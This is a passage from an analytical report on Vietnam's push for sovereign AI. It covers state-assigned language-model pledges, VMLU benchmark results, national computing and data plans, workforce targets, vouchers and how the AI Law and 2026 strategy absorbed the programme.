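Hung wanted to use industrial policy to get all this built. "Only with big tasks can Vietnamese enterprises grow into giant corporations," he said in February 2025, quoted in The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam's hi-tech firms urged to master semiconductors, AI technologies*. He therefore argued that the state should place orders with large firms and assign them national responsibilities, which he called both their duty to the country and their opportunity.

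Several firms had accepted tasks at a forum that January, and VnExpress reported what they promised:

- **VNPT**, a state telecoms group, would master generative AI by 2027, including a Vietnamese language model with at least 100 billion parameters.
- **MISA**, a software company, would invest 2,500 billion dong (about $100 million) over five years in a model of at least the same size, specialised in legal documents, accounting, tax and business management.
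- **FPT** promised people more than models: it would train 50,000 AI engineers by 2030 and teach AI skills to half a million IT workers.
- **Viettel**, which already had the 2023 language-model task, took on telecoms and chips, including chips that run AI on devices.

The prime minister's Decision 1131 of 12 June 2025 listed 35 strategic technology products, with Vietnamese language models first and virtual assistants second, Khanh Phuong (2025) reported in *Gov't announces 11 strategic technology groups*. Eight days later, more than 20 agencies, firms and universities formed the Au Lac AI Alliance to develop Vietnamese language models, according to Phương Anh (2025) in *Vietnam officially has the AI Alliance*.

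Decision 21, dated 30 April, replaced Decision 1131 on 1 July 2026. It cut the list to 30 products and put language models, assistants and specialised AI into a single item. VietnamPlus (2026) reported that this item is in the group of products with established markets that can drive growth directly. Specialised chips are in the other group, which includes technologies meant to strengthen national autonomy in security and defence. Hung had wanted Vietnamese models for both growth and self-reliance, and the new list classes them mainly as a source of growth.

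Being on the list can help a company win state incentives. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, advised companies to consider matching their technical descriptions and business plans to the list's wording. The advice is sensible, but it shows how a firm might earn the label "Vietnamese language model" without building a better model.

The pledges have a similar weakness because they measure success in parameters, and a firm can obtain 100 billion parameters by downloading an open-weight model of that size. The pledges also overlap. VNPT and MISA each promised a very large model, and Viettel built one too. By August 2026 the draft strategy proposed eight Vietnamese models, up from five in June, according to Viet Nam News' *Developing AI capabilities suited to Việt Nam's needs* (2026). Some duplication is useful, since a single supplier could become complacent, but the firms compete for the same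 scarce chips and engineers. In 2023 VietNamNet suggested that they leave general chat to ChatGPT and focus on specialised assistants for Vietnamese businesses and agencies.

Large orders can build strong firms if the state stops supporting those that fail. In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to develop national AI models and planned to drop the weakest at regular reviews. Hung's ministry had designed a test that could have helped decide which firms to drop in Vietnam. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether a firm that received a task deserved to keep it.

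### What the firms built

Most of the comparable scores come from VMLU, a set of 10,880 multiple-choice questions in Vietnamese on 58 subjects, from primary-school mathematics to tax law. Zalo AI, part of VNG, released it in November 2023 with the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | How the developer made it | Weights | VMLU average |
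|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGPT-1.6B | VinBigdata | 1.6 billion | From scratch | Private | 42.3 (January 2024) |
| PhoGPT-7B5 | VinAI | 7.5 billion | From scratch | Open | 24.0 (January 2024) |
| VNPTAI.IO-14B | VNPT | 14 billion | Adapted from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 | Private | 55.8 (March 2024) |
| KiLM-13b | Zalo | 13 billion | From scratch | Not stated | 66.1 (2024) |
| VT-Super-120B | Viettel | 120 billion | Adapted from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super | No release announced | No score in the announcement |

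On the same test, GPT-4 scored 65.5 and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 66.4, so KiLM nearly matched a model more than five times its size. The KiLM score comes from Doanh Nhân Plus and the others from VMLU's 2024 leaderboard. VNG, which built KiLM, was not among the firms reported as taking on language-model tasks in early 2025.

Viettel announced its large model in May 2026. The company started from Nemotron 3 Super, trained it further on Vietnamese text, including administrative documents and real conversations, and then refined it with example answers and reinforcement learning. Viettel AI's *Viettel Trains 120-Billion-Parameter Vietnamese Sovereign AI Model* (2026) presents the model as a step towards sovereign AI. Viettel's approach counts as adapting on the scale of independence used earlier.

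Viettel's choice of base model also undercuts its argument from 2023. Quan had wanted a clean model because foreign ones were trained on the whole internet, and Viettel has now built on one of those. Nvidia publishes much of Nemotron's training data, so Viettel's engineers can at least inspect more of it than they could with most open-weight models.

FPT's best-documented contribution is a dataset of 900,000 invented profiles of Vietnamese people, based on official statistics, which it released with NVIDIA in June 2026 (FPT and NVIDIA, 2026). Any developer may use the profiles commercially. None of the developers in the table has published a count of its model's active users.

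### How far the scores can be trusted

The 2024 results do not settle whether firms should adapt models or train their own. VinBigdata's adaptation of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 37.0, against 23.0 for the original. PhoGPT, of similar size but trained from scratch, did no better than guessing. Stanford AI Lab's *Crossing Linguistic Horizons* likewise found that open models adapted to Vietnamese for the study outperformed the Vietnamese models then available. But ViGPT, which VinBigdata trained from scratch on Vietnamese text, beat the company's Llama adaptation with less than a quarter of the parameters.

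VMLU's organisers warned against trusting the leaderboard too much. Teams enter by uploading a file of answers, which could come from GPT-4 or even from people, and outsiders cannot check a private model. Many of the questions come from exams available online, so they may be in a model's training data. Zalo also helped create the test on which its model did well, although this is not evidence of cheating.

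*VMLU Benchmarks* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough published comparison, adding tests of reading, reasoning and conversation to its multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o scored 74.0 on the multiple-choice questions when it answered directly and 78.3 when it reasoned first. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, scored 72.4 and 74.2. Qwen2.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on reading, 96.8 to 96.3. Most of the researchers worked at Zalo, but they did not test a model from any Vietnamese firm.

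Their results show how quickly a home-built model can lose its lead. Qwen2.5's 14-billion-parameter version scored 66.4 when answering directly, about the same as KiLM, although the prompts may have differed. Alibaba released it in September 2024, within months of KiLM, and anyone could download it free. A ministry that only wanted a good model of that size no longer needed Zalo's, though Zalo's engineers had gained experience they couldn't have got by downloading a model.

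The only results for 2026 are company claims. Viettel said its May model was the most accurate of its size, and in July Viettel AI (2026) reported strong early results for VAI-LLM, a model it developed with Nvidia on the same base. Neither announcement gives scores in its text. A high score alone would not show what Viettel had added, because Nemotron might already do well in Vietnamese. A useful comparison would give Nemotron, Viettel's version and a current global model the same unpublished legal questions and the relevant laws. VietNamNet reported that CMC, another Vietnamese technology group, had created a legal test called VLegal-Bench and planned to release its data and rankings in stages through 2026. CMC also sells AI, so someone else should run the test.

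## Computing power, data, skilled people and a home market

A Vietnamese language model needs chips to run on, text to learn from, engineers to build it and customers to pay for it. Hung made promises about all four, and the National Assembly put most of them into law in some form. By late 2026, however, Vietnam's known AI machines belonged to companies, and the national supercomputing centre and the open dataset were still plans.

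### The supercomputing centre

In February 2025, Hung proposed a high-performance computing centre for AI. Hạo's *Put AI on par with essential infrastructure for Vietnam to break through* reported that by September Hung was listing a supercomputing centre among the main parts of his programme. In his December article, Hung wrote that Vietnam was "rapidly building" both the centre and an open AI dataset.

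The project had barely begun when Tran Minh Tuan, deputy director of the digital technology institute at Hung's ministry, described it at a conference fifteen days after that article appeared. He said the centre would cost an estimated 7.5 trillion dong, with a pilot phase in 2026–2027, a main phase in 2028–2030 and a final phase lasting until 2035, VietNamNet reported. A second VietNamNet report converted the budget to $310 million, but it was nearer $285 million at the exchange rate of the time. Neither report gives a site, an owner or a number of chips. In August 2026, Entrepreneur's *Vietnam Seeks Sovereign AI; Nvidia Says the Country Needs More GPUs* still described the centre as something that a five-year science plan "envisages". The government does not appear to have announced an approved budget, a builder or a start of construction.

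The budget is also small for a project meant to support a country's AI for ten years. The police ministry's first National Data Centre cost 16.8 trillion dong, and Viettel is putting 17.5 trillion into a single site near Hanoi, according to the chamber of commerce VCCI (2025). At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the project's entire budget would buy about 7,000 chips. The first ones bought would need replacing well before 2035.

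Da Nang's council approved a smaller public project, a computing system for chip design and AI to be built between 2025 and 2028 for just over 200 billion dong (about $8 million), according to Lao Động's *Da Nang invests more than 200 billion VND to build technology infrastructure*.

### What the existing machines can do

Viettel's machines are the best documented. In June 2026, TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, placed one of Viettel's clusters 60th in the world, at 40.21 petaflops. (One petaflop is $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second.) The listing doesn't say how many Nvidia H200 chips the cluster uses, but its 123,264 processor cores exactly match 107 standard eight-chip servers, which would hold 856 chips.

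On 6 February 2026 Viettel announced a newer system built from Nvidia's DGX B200 servers, each of which holds eight chips, according to VOV's *Viettel launches Vietnam's first Nvidia DGX B200 supercomputer for AI development* (2026). VNA's *Resolution No 57* gives its speed as 1.5 exaflops, or 1,500 petaflops. Viettel quoted that speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is far quicker and far less precise than the 64-bit arithmetic used in the ranking, so it can't be compared directly with the ranked cluster's speed, though the figure is almost forty times as high. Nvidia advertises 72 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic for one such server, so Viettel probably has about 20 of them, with some 160 chips. That likely makes the newer system the smaller of the two. Viettel has offered to share it with research institutes and other firms.

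Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about $4.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A hundred chips would finish in about 12 days, and 856 chips in a day and a half. These are the author's estimates, based on the same rule of thumb and chip speed as the earlier examples. Developers of the leading models rarely publish their totals, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. That is roughly 12,000 times as many, and would take the 856 chips 46 years. Viettel's hardware is therefore good enough to train small models from scratch or to adapt large ones, but far too limited to compete with the leading laboratories.

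Nvidia estimates that Vietnam has 10,000–15,000 AI chips, compared with 50,000–60,000 in South Korea, which plans to reach 200,000–250,000 within five years (Bạch, 2026, *Vietnam, NVIDIA discuss expanded AI cooperation*). South Korea has about half as many people as Vietnam, so it already has roughly eight times as many chips per person.

The shortage may be less acute than these totals imply. FPT's two AI data centres, in Vietnam and Japan, were running at about 70% of capacity, according to the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *越南人工智能产业报告* (2026), a study of Vietnam's AI industry written for Chinese investors. That is a healthy rate for a rented facility, but it doesn't suggest that many Vietnamese firms are waiting for chips.

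### Nvidia's offer, imported chips and the power supply

Nvidia's estimate came with four proposals, which its head for Southeast Asia, Vikram Rao, put to Hung's successor in August 2026:

- help Vietnam build its own language model from Nvidia's open models and tools
- draw up a national plan for computing capacity, covering the state, firms, universities and researchers
- expand Nvidia's training programmes to the whole country and build them into curricula
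- connect Vietnamese AI companies with markets abroad, starting in Southeast Asia

The minister, Vu Hai Quan, asked for a joint action plan with tasks, resources and dates. Most of the offer suits Vietnam's aims, and a national capacity plan would be useful whoever suggested it. But Nvidia sells the chips, and engineers learn to work with them through its models and courses, so it has a strong incentive to conclude that Vietnam needs more chips. The government should get its own estimate of demand before it agrees to a number.

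Vietnamese chips will not replace Nvidia's soon. By February 2025 Viettel had designed two chips for 5G base stations and planned others that would run AI on devices, VnExpress reported. FPT launched a chip for connected medical devices in 2022 and had it made in South Korea. These are achievements in chip design, but none of these chips trains a large model. Vietnam's first chip factory is due to start trial production in 2028 with 32-nanometre technology, according to the Shanghai Academy. Leading chipmakers were selling chips of that generation around 2010.

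Electricity supply is another limit. Power cuts in northern Vietnam in May and June 2023 cost an estimated $1.4 billion, or 0.3% of GDP. Tuan listed the lack of large-capacity power supply among the country's main problems in AI. The first phase of a planned data centre in Ho Chi Minh City would use up to 50 megawatts for about 28,000 chips, VOV5 reported. At that rate, 200,000 chips, the lower end of South Korea's target, would need about 360 megawatts. Vietnam's 41 commercial data centres have a combined designed capacity of 221 megawatts.

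Vietnam's power stations can generate more than 80,000 megawatts, so the country could spare 360. The difficulty is delivering that much power to one site without interruption. The Shanghai study notes that a company can install chips faster than it can get a grid connection, a substation and cooling, and warns Chinese firms not to treat planned capacity as capacity they can sell.

The Ho Chi Minh City project is an example of the delays. VOV5 gave its opening date as the end of 2026, while W.Media's *Vietnam's US$2 billion AI data center to start construction in April* (2026) gave the end of 2027. The project could more than double the number of AI chips in Vietnam. But its developers include a foreign investor and it will also serve foreign customers, so only part of its computing power will be available for Vietnamese models.

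### Open data and protected data

Hung paired open data with protected data. The open data was the promised AI dataset. Under the computing project, his ministry would run an open data centre for AI inside the National Data Centre. Access would be free or at a reduced price, depending on the user. By 2030 the centre would offer 200–400 billion tokens of Vietnamese text. By 2035 it would add pictures, video, sound and specialised data for fields such as healthcare and law.

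That much text would meet much of a small model's training needs. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that a model can train on the same text about four times with little loss compared with training on new text. So training four times on 250 billion tokens could give about the same result as training once on the trillion in the example above. A frontier model would still need many times more text, most of it in other languages.

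The Ministry of Public Security opened National Data Centre No. 1 in August 2025, but a year later its director told visiting officials that the centre would build Vietnamese-language and specialised datasets "in the coming period", according to the ministry's *National Data Center requested to master core technologies* (2026). Tuoi Tre News' *Building AI capabilities tailored to Vietnam's needs* (2026) reported that the centre's priorities also include data for detecting fake news and AI-generated media and for monitoring malware. A police ministry can use such data, but it is of little help to a firm building a tax assistant.

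The centre does not appear to have released an open dataset for training AI. The science ministry launched a "national database on AI systems" on 28 August 2026, but this is a register that helps officials monitor AI products. In a 2025 survey cited by the Shanghai study, half of Vietnam's AI suppliers said they rarely or never get standard datasets.

If the state publishes a large, clean collection of Vietnamese text, Google and Alibaba can download it too, and their models will improve along with Viettel's. Vietnamese users would gain, which may be reason enough to publish it, but only the protected data could give Vietnamese developers a lead.

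The AI Law allows a middle course by dividing the national database into open data, "conditional open data" and commercial data, according to Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 2)* (2026). The state could, for example, let approved firms train models on medical records inside the centre without taking copies away. That would serve Hung's aim better than either publishing all the data or closing it off. It would also give the police ministry control over access to the most valuable data in the country, so the rules on access matter a great deal.

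### Who would train whom

Hung's comparison with the old literacy campaign shows that he wanted everyone to learn to use AI. He also wanted "high-quality" specialists. He does not seem to have set a numerical target for either, and the figures in circulation come from other people and organizations.

| Target | Who set it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 AI engineers trained | Truong Gia Binh, chairman of FPT | By 2030 |
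| 1,000 specialists in AI and high-performance computing | The computing project of Hung's ministry | By 2035 |
| 10,000 learners at ten university AI centres | The prime minister's Decision 2146 | 2026–2030 |
| Every official using AI weekly | The 2026 national AI strategy | By 2030 |

Báo Văn Hóa's *10 trường đại học, học viện phát triển trung tâm đào tạo* (2026) reported in November that the university centres are also supposed to produce 50 applied products.

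The numbers cannot be added together, because a "learner" may take a short course while a "specialist" may need a doctorate. FPT's figure is by far the largest, but Binh pledged in the same speech that FPT would earn $5 billion a year abroad by 2030, so many of those engineers will presumably work for foreign customers rather than on Vietnamese AI projects.

Teaching AI from first grade was also Binh's idea. He proposed it at the September 2025 conference where Hung gave his speech, arguing that nobody can predict which jobs will exist when today's six-year-olds finish university, VietNamNet reported. FPT runs schools and a university, so it would benefit from the change. The AI Law puts basic AI into the compulsory school curriculum but doesn't set a starting age.

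General literacy is easier to deliver than advanced skills. The 2025 survey found that 45% of AI suppliers lacked highly skilled staff, and school lessons will not help them for a decade. Keeping experts is another problem. Nvidia bought the medical AI firm VinBrain in December 2024, and a few months later Qualcomm, another American chip company, bought the generative AI unit of VinAI, which had built PhoGPT. The engineers at both may well stay in Hanoi and pass on what they learn, but they now work on the American companies' plans. The new strategy promises to attract leading experts, including Vietnamese living abroad, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Gov't approves National AI Strategy*. To recruit them, Vietnam will have to compete with those companies on pay and access to chips.

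### Creating customers

Hung called the domestic market "the cradle" of Vietnamese AI companies. His main tools were vouchers and the ministry's Technology Innovation Fund. In September 2025 he promised at least 40% of the fund for AI use, but in December he promised "at least 30-40%". He did not say how large the fund was, so the amount of money can't be calculated from either figure.

The ministry also drafted a decree for a separate National AI Development Fund, which the AI Law provides for. TechNode Global reported that the state would put in at least 30 trillion dong ($1.14 billion) over time, starting with 1 trillion. The 30 trillion dong is four times the computing centre's planned budget.

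Providing Hung's promised $10 assistant to 100 million people would cost $1 billion, or $12 billion a year if he meant a monthly price, which is more than 2% of GDP. Even the lower figure would use up nearly all of the planned AI fund. He may have expected citizens to pay, but they can already use versions of ChatGPT and Gemini for free.

The computing is more manageable, at least for a simple assistant. Suppose each person's assistant reads and writes 5,000 tokens a day. With a 7-billion-parameter model, and chips that each perform $10^{14}$ useful operations a second when answering questions, this would take about 800 chips on average and perhaps 2,400 at busy times. Vietnam has that many. A model ten times the size would need about 24,000 at busy times, which is more than Nvidia thinks the country has. These are again the author's estimates, and they would rise in proportion to use. Hung's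 assistant for everyone is therefore feasible if it is modest, but most people would already have a better one on their phones.

The case for helping Vietnamese suppliers anyway is the infant-industry argument. New firms start out worse than established ones and improve by serving customers, so without early customers they never catch up. This fits AI fairly well, since a firm whose assistant is used in fifty tax offices can learn from their complaints. Economists usually require that the industry eventually survive without help (John Stuart Mill's condition) and that its later benefits exceed the cost of the help (Charles Bastable's). Hung did not say how either condition would be tested or when the support would end.

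The cost can be larger than the subsidy. For example, a $500 voucher might lead a firm with ten office workers to choose a Vietnamese assistant over a better foreign one. If the weaker tool saves each worker ten minutes less a day, the firm loses over 400 hours a year. At $1.50 an hour, roughly an average Vietnamese wage, that time is worth about $625.

Vouchers also help firms make a first purchase, which may not be the main difficulty. About 12% of small and medium-sized firms had tried AI in 2024, but fewer than 5% were still using it a year later, according to the Shanghai study. The reasons were cost, technical difficulty and too little help with using it. (Tuan said that 61.2% of Vietnamese enterprises were deploying AI, so the surveys must be counting different things.) A voucher that paid out partly when a firm renewed its subscription would reward suppliers for tools that people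 keep using. Letting firms spend it on any product that passed a common test would be better still, though fewer sales would then go to Vietnamese companies.

### What the law and the new strategy did with his programme

The AI Law turned several of Hung's phrases into legal duties. Under the law, national AI infrastructure is "strategic infrastructure", and the state must provide computing, shared data and Vietnamese language models as public services. The law also prioritizes mastering core AI technologies and promotes open-source software as a way to greater autonomy.

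This also made it easier to apply his rule that important applications must run on Vietnamese AI infrastructure. Under Article 16, the prime minister will list the essential sectors whose important systems must run on the national infrastructure, which includes what companies build. A ministry could therefore comply by using Viettel's servers, without waiting for the supercomputing centre. The article doesn't require the model itself to be Vietnamese.

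The vouchers changed more in the law. Hung had offered them to small firms that wanted to use Vietnamese AI, but the law offers them to startups, small firms and research groups with "feasible innovation projects", to spend on computing, data, Vietnamese-language models, testing and advice. A company developing a diagnostic tool would qualify easily, but a restaurant that wants help with its bookkeeping might not. The ministry does not appear to have published how many vouchers it has issued. The law's chapters on infrastructure and business support include neither the 30–40% share nor the $10 assistant.

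The strategy came after Hung had left. Deputy prime minister Ho Quoc Dung signed it on 28 August 2026 as Decision 1671, according to the State Bank of Vietnam. The strategy keeps Hung's idea of "AI transformation", by which he meant reorganising institutions around AI rather than just adding it to existing work. It also sets a goal of at least ten Vietnamese AI brands, the same number as in the 2021 strategy.

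Its headline targets for 2030 mostly concern use and economic results. They include an AI economy worth about 6% of GDP, $5 billion in exports, AI in about 60% of enterprises and AI support for all online public services, Viet Nam News reported. A firm that rents a foreign model counts towards the 60% as much as one that uses Viettel's. Days before the approval, the draft still proposed a platform to coordinate the country's computing capacity. The platform would share machines that companies already own, and could be running years before a national supercomputing centre opens.
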